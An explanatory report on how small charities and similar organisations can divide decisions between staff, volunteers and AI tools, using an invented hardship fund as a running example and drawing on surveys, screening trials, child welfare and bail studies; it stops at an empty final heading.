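# Human judgement and ethical review in AI-assisted decisions in small organisations

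## AI-assisted decisions in small organisations

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or a resource that a human makes with a recommendation, score, summary or draft from an AI system. Examples include a charity worker picking grant winners from an AI's ranking, a clinic receptionist booking patients in the order of urgency that a triage tool suggests, and a shop owner interviewing only the five applicants with the highest scores from a recruitment tool. The arrangement suits organisations with little time and money because software processes the paperwork and a person still makes the final decision. However, that person's judgement may add little if they have only two minutes for each case or don't feel free to disagree.

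Many uses of AI, such as tidying meeting minutes with a chatbot, fall outside the definition because they do not decide anything about anyone. Weinert and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Australian Charities*, draw a similar line between systems that make administration more efficient and systems directly involved in assessing eligibility, setting priorities and triage. Summaries are harder to classify. Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Your AI Path*, describe Mobile Pathways, a US immigration nonprofit with a budget of about $1 million, which gives vetted legal aid workers a tool that turns public government records into a legal history and a snapshot of a client's case. Even if the snapshot contains no recommendation, a worker who uses it to plan the client's next step depends on what the tool included and omitted, so the plan is also an AI-assisted decision.

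### Output, review, decision and responsibility

The example used throughout is an invented hardship fund, a local charity that makes small grants to people who cannot pay an urgent cost, such as rent arrears or replacing a broken cooker. It has two part-time staff and six volunteers, and it receives 200 applications a month. An AI checks each form against the fund's rules and proposes 150 approvals and 50 refusals, with a short reason for each. Applicants hear nothing until a member of staff or a volunteer acts on the proposal.

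Suppose a woman asks for £180 towards a cooker. The AI proposes a refusal on the grounds that her household income is above the fund's limit. On Tuesday a volunteer looks at the form and the proposal and leaves the proposal unchanged. On Thursday a part-time staff member confirms the refusal and sends the letter. A month later the woman complains, and the trustees (the people who govern the charity) have to reply.

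This case involves an output, a review, a decision and responsibility for the result, which most people would combine by saying "The AI turned her down." The AI's output was a proposal with a reason, and by itself it changed nothing for the applicant. The review was the check that the volunteer, as reviewer, made of that output before it took effect. The decision was the act that took effect, in this case the refusal that the staff member confirmed. Responsibility means having to answer for the result, explain it and put it right if it was wrong, and here it lies with the charity and its trustees.

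The distinction between an AI's output, a decision, a review and final judgement matters because small changes in procedure can turn one into another. If the software sends refusal letters automatically on Friday unless somebody objects, the AI's output becomes the decision in every case that nobody opened. Final judgement is the power, in practice as well as on paper, to accept, change or reject what the AI proposes. Using that power to depart from the AI's recommendation is an override. A volunteer who can tick a box marked "checked", but has to find a busy manager before changing anything, carries out a review without holding final judgement. The common phrase "human in the loop" describes a much weaker condition, in which a person must act before an AI output takes effect. A single click on "approve all" satisfies it.

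The UK's Fundraising Regulator holds charities accountable for their use of AI in fundraising, including output from third parties, according to Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising*. Responsibility is nevertheless what organisations are most tempted to pass to somebody else, usually the supplier. Andrew Harper, deputy chief executive of the Christian investment manager Epworth, made a moral argument against this to a London audience in September 2026, according to Civil Society's *An AI policy ‘nobody has read is not governance’, charities warned* (2026). He thought it a mistake to let AI vet, approve or reject people who seek a charity's help, because somebody must be able to answer for the decision and a computer "cannot repent". His objection does not obviously rule out the hardship fund's arrangement, in which people confirm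 every refusal, but it does raise doubts about it. Weinert and Wang point out that charity governance assumes decision-makers can understand and explain their decisions. A staff member who knows only that the AI rejected an application would struggle to explain the refusal.

### Help wrongly refused and help wrongly given

The fund's AI can wrongly propose refusing somebody who qualifies under the rules, or propose a grant to somebody who does not. Either error takes effect if the reviewer lets the proposal stand. Reviewers can also cause either error by changing a correct proposal.

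Any mistake among the 50 proposed refusals means refusing someone who qualifies, and any mistake among the 150 proposed approvals means approving someone who does not. A fund that reviews the refusals but accepts the approvals unchecked will therefore never find money going to the wrong people. A single accuracy figure also fails to separate the two errors. If a supplier advertises 95% accuracy, the fund should expect about ten wrong proposals a month, but it cannot tell from the figure whether that means ten families without a cooker or ten grants outside the rules.

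For most hardship funds, a wrong refusal probably does more damage than a wrong approval, though this depends on the fund. A wrong refusal harms a person who is already short of money, and it tends to stay hidden because the fund learns of it only if that person complains. Weinert and Wang stress that people in this position have limited capacity to challenge a decision or find support elsewhere. Wrong approvals can also harm people because the fund's money is finite. A grant to someone outside the rules in the first week can leave nothing for a qualifying family in the fourth. Stricter instructions to the AI will usually reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong refusals, and looser ones do the reverse, so the fund cannot simply reduce both errors at once.

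"Wrong" here means wrong by the fund's own rules. A refusal can follow the rules and still be unfair, for example if they treat money controlled by an abusive partner as the applicant's income. Catching such cases requires ethical review, which means deliberately checking whether a use of AI or a single decision is fair, respectful and justified to the people it affects, and not only whether it is accurate.

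### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

The fund's tool runs on a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Developers train such a model on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. For each application, the tool puts the fund's rules and the text of the form into one long document. The model calculates how likely each next fragment of text is, given everything so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. "Refuse" appears because it was a likely continuation of those rules and that form. The answer is often right, because a model has to learn a good deal about rents and incomes to predict text about them well. But unless somebody has added a separate check, nothing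 confirms that the income on the form is above the limit.

The model generates its reason the same way it generates its verdict. If the tool asks for the verdict first and the model writes "refuse", that word becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so it will probably justify refusing whether or not refusal is right. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate on many tasks. That reasoning can still contain errors, and the factors it mentions may not be the ones that decided the result.

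Suppose the applicant in the cooker case gave her pay per fortnight and the model treated it as weekly. Its stated reason would be "household income exceeds the fund's limit", the same words it would have used if that were true. A muddled explanation from a human colleague is a warning sign, and a clear one is mildly reassuring. But a language model writes clearly whether its verdict is right or wrong, so the clarity is almost no evidence that the verdict is right. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, carries the same warning for charity trustees, that AI can produce convincing but inaccurate text. The reviewer has to go back to the form and resist automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it.

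### What marks out small organisations

Much of the research on people who check AI comes from hospitals, courts and laboratories. A hardship fund differs from all three, mostly in ways that put it at a disadvantage.

A small organisation buys its AI tools or uses free ones. Charity Excellence, which supports UK charities, found in 2026 that individual staff or volunteers typically introduce AI through products like Copilot, and that only a very small minority of charities use it with clear oversight or agreed policies. The organisation cannot inspect the model, and the supplier may replace it with a new version at any time. It also often has nobody to ask for technical advice. Three in ten small UK charities rate their IT support and hardware as poor or non-existent, against one in ten large ones, according to Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’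 digital progress*. ICAEW, the accountancy body, reports that 49% of small charities have no trustee with digital expertise.

Volunteers do much of the reviewing at the fund, perhaps for one afternoon a week, and some of them will have left by the spring. A hospital can send a troubling case to an ethics committee whose members had no part in it, but the fund has no such committee. The two people who wrote its rules probably also chose the tool and will hear any complaint, so ethical review has to be part of the ordinary week's work if it is to happen at all.

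Small organisations have the advantage of knowing the people they serve. A volunteer may have heard that an applicant with a broken cooker has lost half her shifts, which isn't on the form. Wong and colleagues argue that frontline staff and communities don't need AI expertise to shape its use well, and are often best placed to name the risks that matter most. Closeness also carries risks, since the volunteer may be related to the applicant.

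### How many use AI, and how many have rules for it

The main source for the UK is the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026, an annual survey compiled by Zoe Amar and Nissa Ramsay. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that it drew 807 responses, 71% of them from charities with incomes up to £1 million. Charity Times counts 570 small charities and 211 large ones. Of all respondents, 79% use AI, up from 76% a year earlier. The share is 92% among larger organisations, according to BHP's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026). If those are the same 211 large charities, the share among the remaining respondents works out at roughly three quarters.

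Small and large charities differ much more in whether they have AI policies than in whether they use AI. Civil Society reports that 36% of small charities have an AI policy. Charity Times reports the same finding but includes charities that are still developing a policy, giving just over a third of small charities and almost four in five large ones. If the Charity Times wording is correct, fewer than 36% of small charities have a finished policy. About 44% of all the charities surveyed take no action to manage the risks of AI. People who answer a survey about digital skills are also likely to be more interested in the subject than average, so the true position of small charities is probably somewhat worse than these figures indicate.

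The other large survey of 2026 had similar results. NTEN, a US body that supports nonprofits in their use of technology, ran it with the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, and received responses from 917 nonprofit leaders and staff in several countries. Wong and colleagues report that 38% of organisations have written guidance on safe and responsible AI use, and that 57% have not yet named a group to oversee that use. Only 403 of the 917 respondents answered the question about guidance. Respondents were volunteers who were offered entry to a prize draw, which is not a reliable way to get a representative sample. The percentages also combine organisations of every size. If the British pattern holds elsewhere, the share of small nonprofits with written guidance is below 38%.

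An organisation can have an AI policy without a review step. The closest figures on review come from surveys by the Blackbaud Institute, which belongs to a company that sells software to nonprofits. Uchida (2026) reports in *Impact and trust* that 42% of nonprofit respondents said they required human review of AI output, and 28% said they assessed AI systems for risks such as bias and inaccuracy. Among donors, 61% called human review important. The 42% figure shows only how many require review, not whether reviewers read what they are given or find any problems in it.

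These surveys cover charities and other nonprofits, but not the small firms and clinics that use AI in the same way. They also provide little evidence of how often AI is used in decisions about people. In *What the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 tells us about the future*, McMinn (2026), whose company sponsors the British survey, lists the common uses as everyday tasks like emails and meeting notes (60%), research (47%) and generating ideas (43%), and puts the use of AI tools to transform services at only 9%. This suggests that only a minority of charities use AI in decisions about people, but the survey categories probably miss some cases. A volunteer who pastes someone's hardship application for a cooker into a free chatbot and asks whether it meets the rules is using AI in such a decision, but might well tick the box for everyday tasks.

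## Ways of dividing a decision between people and AI

The hardship fund could divide its decisions between people and the AI in ways that differ in who looks at the form first, how much human time they take and which mistakes get through. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace most arrangements to three workflows: the AI assists a person, a rule combines their two judgements, or each case goes to either the person or the AI. For a small organisation, it is more useful to split these into six arrangements.

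### The AI recommends and a person approves

In the fund's present arrangement, the AI first proposes a decision, and a reviewer then confirms or overrides it. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, AI assistance of this general kind is by far the most popular workflow. Checking a proposal takes less time than deciding from scratch. At three minutes a case, checking the fund's 200 monthly applications takes ten hours.

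This arrangement fails when the reviewer reads the proposal before the evidence. Someone who has just read "household income exceeds the fund's limit" will probably look for the income figure on the form, find a large number and move on. In the cooker case, a reviewer could mistake a fortnightly wage for a weekly one in this way. In a month when the AI makes no mistakes, a reviewer who confirms everything leaves the same records as a careful one, so the fund can't tell from its files whether the review is effective.

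### The person decides first and then sees the AI's view

Here the volunteer reads the form, writes down "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then opens the AI's proposal. If the two agree, the decision stands. If they differ, the volunteer rereads the form and keeps or changes the first answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a similar habit for doctors. They would form their own hypotheses, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and check any disagreement. The review offers this as a framework, without evidence that it improves results for patients.

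The main drawback is time. At ten minutes a form, the fund's volunteers would need 33 hours a month instead of ten, so the AI supplies a second opinion but saves no work. The arrangement fails if busy volunteers write a token first answer because they know another is coming, or if they drop a correct answer when they read a fluent argument against it. The fund could use the arrangement only for the 50 proposed refusals, but a volunteer who receives only refusals already knows the AI's view. Mixing in 25 proposed approvals would partly hide that view but add about four hours' work.

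### The person and the AI judge separately

In one arrangement, a person and an AI assess the same form without seeing each other's verdict. Somebody then compares the verdicts. Those that match take effect, and people discuss the rest. If a fund's volunteers and its AI differed on 20 of 200 applications, a staff member could go through those 20 with the volunteers.

Some evidence comes from breast cancer screening in hospitals. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, a study by Dembrower and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had picked it out. This did better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*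 (2026), adding an AI reader increased the number of cancers found, but also raised workload by 6% and the rate at which women were called back for tests by 11.3%. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that replacing one of two human readers with AI may simply move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

A small organisation can settle disagreements between a person and the AI with a formula instead of a meeting. One method, from Kerrigan and colleagues, multiplies the AI's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives this verdict when that answer is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance that an applicant qualifies, and the volunteer says "approve". In past cases, volunteers approved 90% of people who qualified and 20% of people who didn't. The two products are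 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the combined chance that the applicant qualifies is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this method loses some of what the person knows, because a bare "approve" doesn't show whether the volunteer was nearly certain or guessing. The method also assumes that, among cases with the same right answer, the person's verdict is unrelated to the AI's output. That is doubtful at the fund because both read the same form. An ambiguous payslip can mislead both in the same way, and discussion won't catch the error because the two verdicts match and nobody looks again.

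### The AI sorts cases and people take the uncertain or serious ones

With sorting, every application goes to the AI first, and the AI's score or flag determines how much human attention each one gets. Some may get none. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of online content moderation, where software usually removes obvious violations and people judge the ambiguous posts.

"Learning to defer" is the study of which cases an AI should pass to a person. The simplest rule is to pass on a case when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of the person's time. Suppose the fund values the harm of a wrong decision at £200 and ten minutes of a volunteer's time at £3. An application with a 1% chance of an AI error has an expected cost of £2 and stays with the AI. One with a 10% chance has an expected cost of £20 and goes to a volunteer.

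This rule ignores the volunteer's own mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that it is a special case, valid when the person's expected error is the same for every application. Their more general approach compares the two error rates case by case. With a cost for human time, it becomes:

(AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time

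*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same condition for systems that pay a fee each time they consult an expert. If the AI has a 10% chance of error and the volunteer 4%, passing the case on gains £12 for £3 of time. But suppose the applicant is self-employed, and the AI gets such accounts wrong 25% of the time and volunteers 30%. The simple rule sends the case to a volunteer and the fuller rule does not, although the AI is very unsure. A sensible fund would send it to the treasurer. Madras and colleagues add that if a reviewer is biased against a group, passing more of that group's cases to the reviewer can make the whole system less fair.

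The cost of reviewers' time also changes from week to week. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who have a queue, where the cost of referring a case to them depends on how busy they are. Three pounds per case may be right in a quiet week, but when 60 forms are waiting, each extra case delays somebody else's grant. The paper also covers systems that get human feedback only on the cases they refer. A fund that learns only from reviewed cases won't discover errors among the others unless volunteers also check a random sample of them.

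It is harder for the sorting system to identify the cases a person would judge better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it cannot do this when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. The AI may classify an application as routine when a volunteer would recognise the address as a hostel that closed in March. Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which language models mostly stated 80–100% confidence regardless of accuracy. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier and newer models may do better, but the fund would be safer with fixed triggers for human review, such as an income within 10% of the limit, a missing document or any proposed refusal.

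#### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested sorting on about 106,000 women at breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks.

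Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

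Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but this comparison doesn't support that claim. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. The evidence for an improvement in the share of cancers detected is statistically stronger. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

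At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The equivalent at the fund would be for one volunteer to read all 200 applications and a second to read perhaps 60 that the AI flags, making 260 readings instead of 400. MASAI provides no evidence for letting the other 140 through with no human reader. Software updates are a further risk, because a cut-off that worked before a supplier's update may sort cases differently afterwards. *Performance across different versions* found that a newer version of one screening model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

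### The AI and people do different sub-tasks

An organisation can divide the work within each case instead of dividing the cases. At the fund, the AI could read the payslips, copy out the figures and list missing documents, while an ordinary spreadsheet compares income with the limit. A volunteer would phone the applicant to ask how urgent the need is and whether anything has changed. A staff member would then decide from the combined file. The AI and the volunteer can work in either order, as long as neither needs the other's results.

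*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses a simplified medical example to explain why this can work better than sorting. An automated system has a patient's vital signs, which leave two equally likely answers. A human expert can take the patient's history, which settles which answer is correct. The system alone is right half the time, and handing the whole case to the expert discards the information in the vital signs. If the expert gives the history to the system, the system gets every case right. For the fund, a two-minute call to find out whether an applicant is paid weekly or fortnightly may help more than a volunteer's opinion of the whole application.

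The weak point in dividing a decision this way is the handoff between parts. A volunteer responsible only for the phone call will assume that the income figure is right, and the staff member will assume that somebody checked it. If the AI copied the wrong figure, everyone after that can work carefully and still refuse the wrong person. One person therefore needs to see both the original form and the assembled file.

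### The AI only drafts or summarises

In the last arrangement, the AI summarises a long application in a paragraph before the decision or writes the letter afterwards, but a person decides without a recommendation from it. This looks like the safest option.

Summaries fail mostly by leaving things out. A reviewer can check each sentence of a summary against the form, but can't notice what is missing without reading the whole form, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Suppose a summary reads "Requests £180 for a cooker. Household income £620 a week. One child." A volunteer would refuse the request on that basis, even without a recommendation from the AI, and wouldn't learn that the £620 was for a fortnight. The fund can reduce this risk by specifying what every summary must contain, including the pay period copied exactly from the form, and by reading some full applications alongside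 their summaries.

Using AI to draft letters carries less risk because the staff member has already made the decision. But the draft can give a reason the staff member never had, and the applicant will rely on that reason if she complains. The staff member should write the reason first, then let the AI improve the wording.

### How people with AI compare with either alone

Most of these arrangements depend on the hope that people and AI do better together than apart. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It covers 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences in performance) from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of g = 0.53. However, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone,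 whichever scored higher, by an average of g = −0.35.

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. Researchers use it to combine results from tests scored on different scales. If volunteers alone averaged 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 would mean that volunteers with AI averaged about 75. A g of −0.35 would mean that volunteers with AI averaged three or four points below whichever did better alone, the volunteers or the AI.

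The same three researchers published an earlier meta-analysis in 2024, mostly about older, non-generative AI, which gave 0.64 and −0.23. The two meta-analyses have almost no studies in common, so the pattern does not come from one unusual set of studies. The shift from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that generative AI has made matters worse, because the newer figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. Choosing the higher scorer afterwards is also a slightly harsh test when the two are close, since the higher score will partly reflect luck. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict what will happen at a particular charity.

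Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two alone. This is some reason to try the arrangement in which the AI copies out figures and a volunteer makes the phone call, but the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. They examined many features one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

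Another reason for caution is that AI agents did the searching, screening, reading and data extraction for the 2026 study. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on another company's model repeat samples of the work. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. These results are good signs, but the samples are small and different models can make the same mistakes.

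### Whether a person should have the last word

Whether combining people and AI improves decisions depends heavily on which is stronger alone. Margondai and colleagues report from the 2024 meta-analysis that combinations beat the better of the two by an effect size of 0.46 where people were stronger, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. A medical trial by Goh and colleagues also found that combining the two fell short where the AI was stronger. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. This was one trial with an old model, but newer models are stronger, so the gap has probably not closed by itself.

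This is a serious argument against leaving the last word with a person. Suppose the fund's AI alone would make 10 wrong decisions a month, and reviewers who can change its proposals make 14. Giving reviewers the last word then leads to 48 more wrong decisions a year, and applicants bear most of the harm. Anyone who defends this arrangement has to say what applicants get in return.

One reply is that benchmarks overstate how accurate AI is in use. Margondai and colleagues list several causes: models may have seen the test questions in training, tests may not measure what they are meant to, and developers often grade their own products. A score on tidy written cases is also a poor guide to how well a model handles blurred photographs of payslips. These are good reasons to distrust a supplier's figure, but they no longer apply once the fund runs its own test. If two people agree on the right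 answers for 100 old applications and the AI still does better than the reviewers, the fund needs a different argument.

Unrecorded facts are a better reason to let a person make the final decision. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, a person with extra information can beat even the best possible prediction from the recorded data. But the person can often add that information. A volunteer who knows that an applicant has lost half her shifts can put that on the form and run the AI again, which lets the volunteer influence the result without making the final decision. Having the final decision matters when the fact is hard to write down, or when the applicant shared it in confidence and it should not go into the software.

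Accountability is the most common argument for giving a person the last word, but its strength depends on what that person can do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. Margondai and colleagues report that Green surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot do what such policies ask of them. If a volunteer signs off a decision but could not have spotted the error in it, the applicant learns who signed it but gets no explanation. Alternatively, the trustees could answer for a system that they chose, tested and can correct, with a person deciding only appeals. But appeals don't help applicants who never complain, so accountability is a stronger reason for a human last word on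 refusals than on approvals.

Consent is harder to use as an argument for either AI or human decisions. Someone who needs a cooker will agree to almost any process, so a ticked box on the form is poor evidence that she accepts a decision by software, or by a volunteer who may know her neighbours. The fund can at least tell applicants truthfully who decides and let them ask for a person. If it promises a human decision and the volunteer clicks "approve all", the fund has misled them, however accurate the AI is.

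Some decisions need human judgement because they depend on values about which people disagree, and this is true however accurate the AI is. For example, there is no agreed answer against which to score an AI on whether money controlled by an abusive partner should count as income, or whether a cooker matters more than a school uniform when only £200 is left. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in the work of human oversight. Trustees should settle the questions they can foresee in the rules, because this would treat applicants more consistently than leaving them to six volunteers with different sympathies. In cases the trustees did not foresee, somebody still needs the authority to say that a rule gives the wrong result.

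For the hardship fund, these arguments probably justify giving a person the final say on every refusal and on any case that raises a question of values. They are much weaker for arithmetic, where a reviewer who disagrees with the AI should have to point to the wrong figure. They also hold only if the reviewer has enough time to read the form and enough authority to change the result. If the fund cannot provide both, it would do better to admit that the AI is making the decisions and then ask whether it should be.

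## What staff and volunteers know, and when they should override the AI

Reviewers can improve on the AI's proposals when they know something the AI doesn't. People at the hardship fund have four kinds of knowledge to draw on: the rules, the local area, facts about an applicant that are not on the form, and practised judgement that they find hard to put into words. Much of this knowledge is more useful when it informs the AI's proposal than when reviewers use it to override the proposal afterwards.

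### Four kinds of expertise

A staff member who has worked at the fund for six years knows how the trustees interpret their rules. For example, they leave a lodger's wages out of "household income" and treat a broken fridge as urgent if somebody keeps insulin in it. If nobody has written these interpretations down, the AI works from the wording alone and gets such cases wrong. They therefore belong in the written criteria, where the AI and all six volunteers can use them. Overrides would help only the applicants whose forms happened to reach someone who knew the interpretations.

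Local knowledge can change how people interpret a figure. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide for aid workers, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026), points out that a number can look normal in one context and signal a crisis in another. The guide also makes people responsible for noticing what the data leave out. If applications from one estate stop, the AI has nothing to process, but a volunteer may know that the library where people filled in the form has closed. Local facts that affect many applicants, such as a hostel closure, can go into the AI's instructions as dated notes. Volunteers' local knowledge goes out of date too, so somebody should check the notes now and then.

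When staff or volunteers know a fact about one applicant, such as that she has lost half her shifts, they should add it to the case file with its source before the AI assesses the form, and override the AI only if that fails. Volunteers know some applicants and have never met others, so these corrections will tend to favour people with friends at the fund. It would be fairer to phone all 50 people the AI proposes to refuse each month and ask whether anything has changed. At two minutes a call, this would take under two hours.

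Practised judgement is the hardest kind to use well. A volunteer who has taken hundreds of calls may hear a pause before "my husband deals with the money" and suspect that the applicant controls none of the income on her form. The volunteer should record that suspicion before seeing the AI's view, so that the fund can learn over time how often her hunches are right. Meanwhile, the hunch is a reason to ask the applicant another question, which may establish the facts.

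This kind of judgement comes from doing the work, so it may fade when the AI does more of it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors experienced in colonoscopy. After their clinics introduced AI, the rate at which the doctors found growths without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection.

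### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a person should depart from a formula. They distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues, from statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the dispute in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which includes the best-known argument for departing from the formula.

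Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but this one is certain and almost certainly rules out the trip. The equation also leaves out whether he looked tired this morning, but that is only weak evidence about whether he will go.

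Although everyone accepts the broken leg case, formulas have usually done at least as well as people. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, so in more than half it had no large advantage. But a formula is inexpensive and gives the same answer every time, which is a reason to use it even when it is only as accurate as a person.

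People probably override the formula too often because each exception feels justified to the person making it. Most of these exceptions rest on a weak impression, such as "he looked tired", rather than a decisive fact the formula missed, such as a broken leg. People also seem to be good at gathering information but worse at combining it, which supports letting volunteers make the phone calls while a spreadsheet applies the income limit.

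This research supports the fund's spreadsheet more directly than its AI. The formulas in these studies were mostly equations or tables built from past cases, and they gave the same output for the same input. The fund's language model reads a rulebook and a form, and nobody has fitted it to what later happened to applicants. It can also misread a payslip, an error that an equation given the correct income cannot make. A volunteer who disagrees with the AI may therefore be correcting a plain mistake, which hardly arises in the classic dispute.

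### When child welfare staff corrected mistaken scores

Some of the best field evidence for human overrides comes from a software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20. The fault fed wrong data into some of the scores, and the county discovered it only later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw on 11,802 reports with the scores that correct data would have produced.

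The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 66% of the cases with this label but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline staff had picked out real problems.

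However, staff still acted on more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels, and they showed little sign of noticing when scores below the highest ones were too high. "Mistaken" here means only that a score differed from what the tool should have shown, whether or not the intended score would have been right about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records, so they could not test why staff noticed the errors. They think a key reason was that staff could still hear the caller's account and open the county's own records, which held the correct data. Staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and we don't know whether newcomers would do as well. A fund that shows volunteers only the AI's summary would take away the sources that seem to have made these corrections possible.

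### When judges' overrides made decisions worse

Bail judges in a large US city did much worse. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations between October 2016 and March 2020.

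Such overrides are hard to evaluate because a defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the researchers used the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not count as inaccuracy.

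On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points.

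*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the finding about the successful judges as suggestive because the sample had only 62 judges. A tenth of that is about six people, too few to say confidently what good overriders do. The poor average result is much firmer. Angelova and colleagues note a parallel in hiring, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires overall.

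The Allegheny and bail studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. The hotline staff had correct data that the faulty score lacked. The judges were trying to predict better than a working algorithm. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. Volunteers who phone an applicant and learn that she is paid fortnightly are in the same position as the hotline staff, but if they read the same form as the AI and simply feel less sympathetic, they are much closer to the weaker judges.

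### Under-reliance on correct advice

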